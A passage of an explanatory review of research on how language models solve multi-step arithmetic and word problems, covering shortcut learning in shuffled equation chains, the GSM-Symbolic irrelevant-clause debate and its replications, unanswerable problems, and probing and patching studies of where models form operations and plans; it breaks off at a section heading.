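Lin and colleagues required their model to answer immediately. Their problems are chains of equations, such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d. Each equation after the first combines the previous variable with one new number by addition or subtraction, again modulo 23. The model trained on chains of one to five steps. The researchers removed test chains whose earlier steps also occurred in training, so that the model could not rely on remembered intermediate results.

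In the first experiment, the equations were always listed in the order needed to calculate the answer. The model solved all chains of up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model calculates the intermediate results. In the example above, a is 10, d is 15 and c is 16. They took internal states from a second chain that began a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, which changes a to 5 but leaves d at 15. Inserting these states at the first two equations affected the answer, but inserting them at later equations had much less effect. When the second chain began a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, which makes d equal to 9, inserting its states at the later equations also affected the answer. This would be expected if the model finishes calculating d and passes on only its value.

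Another test limited how far back each token could attend. With a window the length of one equation, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window included the result of the previous equation.

The model therefore does compute in steps inside the network, but the fixed order of the equations makes this easier. The variable in each equation comes from the equation just before, so the model can keep a running total as it reads and never has to trace where a variable got its value.

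### Why subtracting a variable breaks the shortcut

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the model on chains with shuffled equations. Accuracy on five-step problems was now only 37% to 43%, varying little with the order of the equations in the test, but it depended heavily on whether a variable came after a minus sign.

In the chain a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, adding the signed numbers in any order gives the right answer, 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, then a is 8, b is 3 − 8 = −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 4 + 18 = 22. Adding the numbers with their printed signs gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is wrong. The right sum is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the numbers that were added to make it.

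The general rule shows why shuffling makes this so difficult. Each step after the first has the form

vᵢ = sᵢvᵢ₋₁ + tᵢnᵢ

where vᵢ is the new variable, nᵢ is the new number, and sᵢ and tᵢ are each +1 or −1. For a chain of k steps, substituting each equation into the next gives

vₖ = (s₂s₃…sₖ)v₁ + Σ (sᵢ₊₁…sₖ)tᵢnᵢ

If the chain never subtracts a variable, every s is +1 and the answer is the sum of the signed numbers. Otherwise, the sign of each number depends on how many variables the later steps subtract. The model therefore has to determine which steps come later, and it can no longer do so from their position in the text.

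Only a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable. A five-step problem has four of these later steps, so about 32% (0.75⁴) of five-step problems contain no subtracted variable. A model that could only chain numbers would solve those problems and few others, which accounts for most of the observed 37% to 43% accuracy.

Patching supports the same explanation. Lin and colleagues examined three-step problems in a larger GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text. When the equations added a variable or subtracted a number from a variable, only the states at the numbers and the output affected the answer. When an equation subtracted a variable, the state at that variable also affected the answer.

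### How stubborn is the shortcut?

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with other models and more training data, and the failure became much less severe. The table gives accuracy on five-step problems with shuffled equations, where guessing would score about 4%. A template here is a chain of calculations without specific variable names. The original training set had 25,000 templates for most lengths.

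| Model and training | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer GPT-2, trained from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24-layer GPT-2, already trained on text | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, with 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| The same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, already trained on text | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

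The researchers stress that every version still does worst when the problem subtracts all four variables, and they conclude that more data does not fix the basic flaw. The table also fits a different conclusion, because the better-trained models must have learned more than simple chaining, which can't solve every problem with one subtracted variable or 95% of those with two, as these models do. Only about one in 256 of the five-step training problems subtracts four variables, so a model gets little practice with them.

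A small model can rely on a heuristic early in training and later learn a more general method. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs in which a variable can take its value from another variable. To answer, the model had to follow up to four of these links and ignore irrelevant chains. It first guessed, then adopted a shallow rule that favoured variables assigned early in the program, and finally learned to follow the links systematically. The programs involve no arithmetic, so they test only half of what a shuffled chain requires.

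The order of the facts can also matter because a model has a limited number of layers. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a small transformer followed three-step chains perfectly but was only 46% accurate on four-step chains. The paper's theory predicts that it can complete four steps only when the facts come in certain orders, because the order affects how many links it can join in each layer. A model that can track variables may therefore still fail on shuffled problems because it has too few layers.

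### The same test on large models

Lin and colleagues also tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) on three-step problems, telling them to give only the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no variable was subtracted to about 30% when two were. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty.

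The researchers found a similar pattern when they wrote the problems as sentences about apples. With the sentences in the order of calculation, accuracy fell from 94% to 28% for GPT-4o and from 98% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers report that order mattered much less than subtraction. That holds for the easier problems, but when Claude had to subtract two variables and the sentences were in reverse order, its accuracy was 5%.

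These errors make it likely that the models used shortcuts, but the researchers did not examine the models' internal computations. A model that computed in steps but often reversed the two sides of a subtraction would make similar mistakes.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the latest models, which are much better at other calculations without written steps. GPT-5.5, for example, answered almost all of Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems this way. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on purpose-written multi-hop questions. To answer one of them, the model must identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly when the question named Belgrade. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question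 described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20% when the model also had to identify the Danube from Einstein's birthplace. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30%, 0% and 0% on the three versions.

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. These estimates come from questions about facts, so they don't show whether Astra can handle subtracted variables. But they suggest that the limits Lin and colleagues found in models from 2024 no longer apply to the best models.

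### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that the model Ye and colleagues trained writes out its steps, while the one Lin and colleagues trained has to finish the whole chain within its layers. At each step, the first model therefore only has to choose the next quantity and do one small calculation internally.

Puduppully and colleagues measured how much written steps matter by training the same network to answer iGSM problems immediately. It solved every problem with up to four operations, 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with 15. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because a single zero can make a whole product zero. With written steps, the network solved 99% of the 15-operation problems.

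The written text can help even when it isn't a readable derivation. When the researchers scrambled the words in the first 30% of the sentences of each training solution, the model learned to write similarly scrambled solutions and still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems. When they trained it on solutions to unrelated problems, it solved only 20%. So the text has to contain something relevant to the problem, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer.

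The training data also reward different methods. Adding up signed numbers often gives the right answer in Lin and colleagues' chains, but it seldom would in iGSM. Many quantities in iGSM depend on several others, some steps multiply, and each subtraction takes one quantity away from another, so a variable always follows the minus sign.

The chains also contain no irrelevant equations. The model has to use every number, so these problems can't test whether it can choose the relevant ones. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. One is mainly about choosing what to calculate before writing it down, and the other about calculating without writing. A model could be good at choosing what to calculate and still use a shortcut when it calculates without writing.

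### What a joint experiment would vary

A decisive experiment would train one network on one family of problems and separately vary the answer format (written or immediate), the sentence order (ordered or shuffled) and the number of subtracted variables. The training problems would also include irrelevant quantities and ask about different parts of the dependency graph, so that the network could not succeed just by working toward the graph's end point. Puduppully and colleagues compared written with immediate answers, but they did not separate the results by the number of subtracted variables.

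Models can also write out only some of their steps. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on chains much like Lin and colleagues', with multiplication and irrelevant quantities added. Some solutions gave every step, some combined several operations into one step, and some left operations out. The more operations a solution combined or left out at a time, the more training examples the models needed. Repeating a small set of examples 64 times helped the models that combined operations but harmed those that left them out.

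Models trained to combine operations in pairs solved long chains with an even number of operations but almost none with an odd number. Further training that rewarded only correct final answers then taught them to perform single operations as well. Researchers who use only one training method could therefore mistake a habit learned from that method for a limit on what the model can learn.

The training signal also affects how well models answer without written steps. According to UChicago Computer Science's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a two-layer model that had failed to learn multiplication without written steps reached 99% accuracy once researchers also trained it to predict the running sums. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* for parity, the task of deciding whether a chosen set of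 bits contains an odd number of ones. If training removes the written steps in stages, a network can learn to solve parity without them, using about as many examples as a network that keeps them. So a joint experiment should include models that first learn to write their steps and then learn to answer without them.

Accuracy alone would not show whether a model plans or takes shortcuts, because either could produce the same score. To test for internal steps, researchers could replace the model's internal value for b and check whether c changes to match, in chains that subtract a variable and in chains that don't. To test for planning, they could change the internal state that marks E as unnecessary and check whether the model then writes a step for E.

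## How irrelevant changes to a problem affect accuracy

Researchers who train a small model choose every problem it learns from. With a large commercial model, they usually don't know what the training text contained, and it may have included the test problems. But they can change a problem without changing its mathematics and check whether the model still solves it. Most of the models below wrote out their steps before answering, so the results are about written reasoning and are little evidence about a single forward pass.

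### GSM8K and an early distraction test

Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and they thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. OpenAI's GPT-3 at first solved 16%, but by 2024 GPT-4o was solving 95%. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems, 146 of which used GSM8K. Because these problems have been so widely copied, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

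In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 of the easier problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. When it wrote out its steps, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but 72% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 63% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 81% when it was not.

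The model solved only 6 of the 100 problems no matter which irrelevant sentence the researchers added. This count exaggerates how often the model failed, because it had to solve about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only about 30% of the time.

The model could solve most of the altered problems, but not consistently. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72% to 78%.

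### Templates and harder variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates that keep each problem's structure but have slots for the names and numbers. Each template also sets conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. The researchers filled each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, with eight worked examples before each problem.

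Changing only the names in a problem made little difference to average accuracy. Changing only the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it further. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One clause added (P1) | Two clauses added (P2) | NoOp clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 63% | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 19% |
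| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79% | 68% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 77% |

The clauses added in P1 and P2 change the answer, so those columns don't measure distraction by irrelevant information. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. P1 adds a lower rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the price to $24. P2 also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

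Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the faster fall in accuracy with each added clause as a sign that models are matching patterns. But a clause can add more than one step, and a discount that depends on the total may be harder to handle than another price band. Calculation errors explain little of the fall. In Gemma 2 9B's solutions to P2 problems, 97% of the written equations were correct. At that rate, even if every solution needed ten equations, about three-quarters of solutions would contain no calculation errors. The model solved only 42% of the problems, so it must often have set them up wrongly.

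### The NoOp clause

NoOp clauses, such as the remark about Oliver's smaller kiwis, misled even the strongest models in the study. In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The listed prices are current, so the answer is $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

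All 25 models did worse on problems with a NoOp clause than on the originals. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, which is the source of the often-quoted 65% figure. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32 points lower than on the same templates without the clause, and o1-preview's was 15 points lower.

Better examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples with eight versions of the problem the model had to solve, with different numbers and no NoOp clause. This helped some of the weaker models a lot, but others hardly improved. They also used examples from other NoOp problems, with solutions that didn't use the extra clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

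### From lower accuracy to pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues take the lower accuracy as evidence for their hypothesis that models reproduce solution steps from similar training problems.

Their own test with eight versions of the same problem fits this account poorly. A model that copied the steps of the closest example would have had eight correct solutions to copy. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out that the lack of improvement might instead suggest that models struggle to match patterns within a prompt. The account could still hold if associations from training are stronger than anything in the prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this.

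AI has produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, so it is no longer true that models only repeat solutions they have seen. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude. Such proofs do not show how a single forward pass works.

### How much of the drop is chance?

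Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much accuracy varied among their 50 sets of 100 problems, which differed only in names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues replied that some variation is inevitable. If a model has probability p of solving each of N problems independently, the number it solves has variance

N × p × (1 − p)

Gemma 2 9B solved 79% of problems, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 points on a set of 100. The observed figure was 3, so the scores varied less than this simple assumption predicts. The formula's variance is greatest when p is one half, which also explains why scores varied more on the harder variants.

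Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on the new versions. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The Llama result may be a mistake in the data, since Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned counterpart exactly the same score on the new versions, although their scores on the originals were quite different. The table has a similar duplicate for Gemma 7B, one of the three models that did worse.

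Taken together, the models tended to do worse on the new versions, although the evidence for this trend was weak. With only 100 original problems, the test can easily miss a drop of several points, so a non-significant result doesn't mean there was no drop. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, fell by eight points, but the change was not statistically significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters are called, so it makes no sense to treat each version as a separate draw with some chance of success. They showed that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed problem after solving the original. This is good evidence that names can affect its answers, since the numbers were the same. It doesn't establish that the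 model lacks a method for solving the problem, because a model that has one can still make mistakes.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and compared each original problem with its own variants to account for some problems being harder than others. Eight models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, did significantly worse on the variants. In 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance. So some older models had trouble with new versions of familiar problems, but the effect was less general than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested.

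### Larger numbers

The new versions also contained harder sums. Ivanova and colleagues examined a template for a problem about a toy collection. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. They tested two models on plain addition and estimated how often each would get all three of the problem's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82% with the template's numbers and 87% with numbers closer to the original, a gap nearly as large as the model's overall drop of about six points. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was less than one point.

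This is an extrapolation from a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations Gemma 2 9B wrote and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. For solutions with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by about eight.

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in all the problems. For each problem, they added up the logarithms of its numbers,

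γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

so that a number with an extra digit adds about 1 to the total. They then estimated the effects of γ and of the new wording together. In four of the eight models with significant drops, the drop was no longer significant once they had taken γ into account.

Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the worked examples and found different weaknesses in different models. The accuracy drop for Microsoft's Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. The drop for Gemma 2B disappeared when the examples first listed the given quantities and the goal, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Patterns learned in training remained the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. The drop for these models also disappeared when the researchers reworded the examples,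 so the models may just be sensitive to format.

Writing programs doesn't help a model that can already do the arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a method that relied on running code was the least robust of those tested on GSM-Symbolic. If a model sets up a problem wrongly, its code will carry out the wrong calculation.

### Would a sensible reader ignore the clause?

Neither chance nor larger numbers can explain the drop in accuracy on the NoOp problems. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was statistically significant for every model. But concluding that the models rely on pattern matching assumes that a good reader would ignore the added clause. People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader told that five of Oliver's kiwis were smaller than average may think those five are not meant to count.

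*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their NoOp problems, so the replication used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, producing 945 usable problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and found only 117 truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned a bulk discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. A clause that reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers did not qualify because it could change the total.

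The replication then tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited problems, it fell by at most two points, which was not significantly different from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the replication used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their results, so model improvements since then can't explain why its large drop disappeared.

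But the audit may have been too strict. It also rejected a clause saying that the same bags had held 8 kilograms last season, which a careful reader could set aside. The o1-preview mistake about last year's prices involved a similar clause and is hard to defend as a reasonable reading. Since a language model did the filtering, it may also have removed the clauses that confuse language models, even if they would not confuse people. A second auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, kept more of the clauses (36%), but the drops in accuracy were still not significant.

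Given the replication, ambiguous clauses probably caused much of GPT-4o's original drop in accuracy. The replication is less informative about small models such as Phi-3-mini, which had the largest drops, because nobody appears to have tested them on audited clauses.

Irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of children and even some adults in psychological studies cited by Shi and colleagues. None of the studies discussed here gave the NoOp problems to people, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 63%. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the drop to count as a failure of reasoning.

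### Wording, hard variants and other languages

Stronger models are now much less sensitive to superficial changes. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, took the same 100 problems and altered them in seven ways, each at five levels. For the first six, the right answer stayed the same. They included paraphrases, misspellings, changes of layout and irrelevant sentences. Golsefid defined a model's collapse point as the lowest level k at which

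accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the unchanged problems

The stronger models handled paraphrases, misspellings and layout changes well, but they differed more when Golsefid added text. Irrelevant or unnecessary sentences sharply reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy but had little effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference that a single robustness score would have hidden.

Random changes can also miss a model's weak points. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that gave a model the most trouble. They first collected 200 correct solutions to versions of a problem and recorded the model's average internal state while it wrote each one. For a new version, they measured how far the state h was from these:

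distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

μ is the mean of the 200 states and Σ describes how they vary. The search changed one slot at a time and kept the versions with the greatest distance. Accuracy fell up to five times as much on these versions as on randomly chosen ones.

The method is designed to find failures, so it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Some of the versions it finds may simply contain harder arithmetic. Solutions at a moderate distance typically had small calculation errors, but those at a large distance often went badly wrong. The seven models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, were all released by the end of 2024, so it is unclear whether newer models have similar weak points.

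Translating a problem also affects accuracy, even though the mathematics stays the same. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated the 100 templates into 14 other languages, with native speakers adapting the currencies and units. They also corrected the English templates. One template's original question was how much more likely it was to roll a number above 3 than two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be either the difference or the ratio. Faults like this may have lowered scores in earlier studies.

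The researchers tested open models of many sizes and estimated how much each factor mattered. Model size had the largest effect, followed by how much text exists in the language. They estimated that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and models that reason at length had smaller gaps between widely and rarely written languages. Neither size nor reasoning at length did much to close the gap for languages whose grammar is very different from English.

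### Distractors in reasoning models

Many recent open models can ignore a lot of irrelevant material when the task is clear. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow a chain of four logical rules hidden among irrelevant ones. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. Training a model to reason at length didn't guarantee high accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while some non-reasoning models remained highly accurate.

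Distractors in word problems still reduced accuracy when they closely resembled the relevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla problems with added sentences that, for example, said how many of the same objects someone else had. Reasoning models did better than others but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also became less accurate as the number of distractors grew, although that test had only 60 problems. A model that is weaker in Bangla than in English may be less able to tell which facts matter, so these drops could be smaller in English.

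None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. They also measure only behaviour and don't show where inside the model the failure occurs, a limitation that *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) notes in earlier work.

### Problems that have no answer

The weakness that has shrunk least is the tendency to calculate an answer when a problem doesn't make sense. Researchers first studied this in children. In a French study from 1980, pupils read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and had to say how old the captain was. Among first- and second-graders, 78% combined the numbers, for instance by adding them to get 36. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that pupils may know such an answer is absurd but believe that a mathematics problem always calls for a number.

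Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems every time, as well as 20 questions from the international PISA tests, of which 15-year-olds solve 41% on average. But when problems had missing information or described an impossible situation, o3 calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time. The models mostly recognised problems where the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers, such as the one about the captain's age, but missed subtler ones more often.

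On a set of classic trick problems, many of which require some knowledge of the real world, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to just under 80% for o3 and 80% for GPT-5. One problem is to work out how many 1-metre planks a carpenter can cut from four 2.5-metre planks. The answer is eight, because each plank yields two and leaves a half-metre piece that is too short to use. Dividing the total length by one metre gives ten, which wrongly counts those leftover pieces.

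Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models go straight from the words to an answer without forming any picture of the situation. They argue this partly from how models generate text, saying that a model asked for three plus two doesn't calculate but has only learned which word usually follows. Experiments have since found mechanisms inside models that do compute sums, so that part of the argument is weak. They also argue, more convincingly, that nearly all the problems in common collections have one definite answer, so models get little practice in questioning a problem or declining to solve it. This could also explain some NoOp errors, since a model that treats every problem as well formed will also tend to treat every number as relevant.

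In Golsefid's tests, every model's accuracy collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore part of it. These failures partly reflect which instruction the model follows, so a model that follows the added command may still be able to do the mathematics. The seventh kind of change made the problem unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. The models reliably did this when essential information was missing or when the problem cited made-up evidence. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, all four models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, did poorly and usually calculated an answer anyway.

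## What happens inside a model when a word problem goes right or wrong

A model that fails a word problem may have misread the story, chosen the wrong operations, used the wrong numbers or slipped in the calculation. Researchers can't distinguish these failures by accuracy alone, so they have used probes and patching to find where a solution goes wrong inside the network. All the models in this section were first trained on ordinary text, and one group of researchers then trained a model further on the tasks they were studying. Some models answered immediately and others wrote out their steps.

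### The operation first, then the numbers

Cheng and colleagues studied how models answer word problems without writing out their reasoning. They generated 3,600 problems of one or two steps, since models often fail longer ones this way, and ran them on Llama-3 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, after the attention and MLP parts of every layer. In Llama, words for the operation, such as "+" and "add", became prominent around layers 13 and 14. The numbers reached the last token at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs began to produce the answer at layer 18.

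Patching supported this order. Two problems both used the numbers 5 and 3, but a character bought things in the first (5 + 3 = 8) and ate them in the second (5 − 3 = 2). Copying the last token's state from the first problem into the second began to restore the answer 8 at about layer 13. When two problems shared an operation but had different numbers, copying began to affect the answer at layers 15 and 16.

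The most informative test used problems with different numbers and different operations, such as 5 + 3 = 8 and 11 − 7 = 4. When the researchers copied the state at layer 14 from the first problem into the second, the probability of the answer 18 peaked. This is 11 + 7, the second problem's numbers with the first problem's operation. From layer 15 on, the copied state also contained the first problem's numbers, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely. By layer 18, the model answered 8.

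The operation also carried over from problems that had letters in place of numbers. Inserting a state from a problem whose answer was x − y into a problem about 5 + 3 made 2 a more likely answer than 8. This worked about as well when the two problems had unrelated stories.

A model that only matched whole problems to remembered answers could not produce 18 here. The operation is an intermediate result that a later step uses. It is less clear how the model chose the operation. In a problem this short, one verb can determine it, so a crude rule linking "buys" to addition would leave the same traces. The researchers followed only the last token, so the model may have computed the operation earlier, at the verb. On ordinary GSM8K problems with letters in place of numbers, Llama-3 8B gave the right expression only 46% of the time without written steps.

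### The same layers in plain sums

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found similar timing when Llama-3-8B solved plain sums, mainly of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 − 15. For roughly the first half of the network, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position, which removed all information about the other numbers. They then let the last token read from the others in only two layers, 15 and 16, and the remaining layers had to produce the answer without reading from the others again. This simplified model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model could solve.

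The numbers therefore reach the last token in about the same layers as in the word problems. But Naganna and colleagues note that the stripped-down model fails on word problems and code. In a word problem, tokens need to exchange information earlier, presumably so that the model can work out what the question is.

The order in which information becomes readable can still differ from the order in which the model uses it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers, on prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". One of the operands often appeared first, around layer 21 on average. The plus sign appeared at layer 37, and the answer became the top prediction only at the end. But when the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the output from a subtraction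 with the same numbers, the right answer's probability fell by more than 30%. The model was therefore already using the operation more than 20 layers before the logit lens could show it. The order that Cheng and colleagues report is more trustworthy because patching gave the same result.

### Janet's ducks in four stages

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended this approach to ordinary GSM8K-style problems and a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In their running example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes a day. Qu and Gomes divide the solution into four stages:

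| Stage | Its result for Janet's problem | Layer where it ends | What changes by that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | Some quantity comes in, two amounts go out, and the rest sells at a unit price | 22 | Probes can no longer read names and objects (accuracy falls from 78% to 53%), but can read the operators |
| Operation planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 | Different kinds of problem move further apart, but no probe shows why |
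| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 | Probes can read the numbers (from chance to 77%) |
| Computation | 18 | 80 | Probes can read the answer (from chance to 93%) |

The layer boundaries come from a separate measurement. Qu and Gomes compared pairs of the model's states just before its answers on 1,200 problems that it solved immediately. Some pairs came from the same template with different names and numbers, and others came from different templates. At layers 22 and 36, only the pairs from different templates became less similar, as if the model were sorting problems by structure. At layer 40, pairs from the same template also became less similar, which is consistent with the numbers arriving there.

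These measurements cover the easier problems, because Llama-3.3-70B solves 24% of the set when it answers immediately and 95% when it writes out a solution. Qu and Gomes repeated the probes on written solutions. Just before the model began to write, the readability of names had dropped less (from 78% to 68%), and neither the numbers nor the answer was readable. The model apparently handles the numbers and the answer while it writes.

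The same four changes occurred in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but the first stage ended about a quarter of the way through Gemma and almost halfway through Qwen. Qu and Gomes also tested multi-hop questions about fictional families. Words for relations, such as "mother", were readable by layer 22, much as operators were. Whether a name belonged to the chain of reasoning became partly readable from layer 39, but the probe never exceeded 66%, so the evidence that factual questions follow the same stages is weak.

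### Where the plan forms

Probes can't easily find a plan because many formulas describe the same solution. Qu and Gomes therefore compared each problem with a version that needs one more operation. They padded the shorter problem with harmless words to match the other's length, and kept only the pairs that the model solved correctly in writing.

In one experiment, they copied the states of the whole problem text from the shorter problem into the longer one at a single layer, then let the model write its solution. They measured

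effect = (L_patched − L_long) / (L_short − L_long)

where each L is the log probability of the longer problem's right answer: after patching, on the untouched longer problem, and on the shorter problem. An effect of 1 means that the model treats the longer problem as if it were the shorter one. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. By then, the model had already passed on most of what it needed from the problem text.

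In another experiment, the researchers followed both problems with the same written solution, which was complete for the shorter problem but lacked a step for the longer one. On the longer problem, the model should keep writing instead of giving its answer. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the solution's last token from the shorter problem into the longer one. At layer 30, this barely increased the model's tendency to give its answer (an effect of 0.08), but at layer 36 the effect was 0.88. Most of this change came through attention.

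Qu and Gomes conclude that the model has a plan by layer 36, but the second experiment would give the same result if the state at that layer held only a signal that the solution was finished. To produce that signal, the model must detect that a step is missing, but it doesn't need a full list of operations. The evidence that the next stage is separate is clearer. When two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect of copying the problem text fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40, so the model takes in the structure and the numbers at different points.

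### How an irrelevant clause spoils the plan

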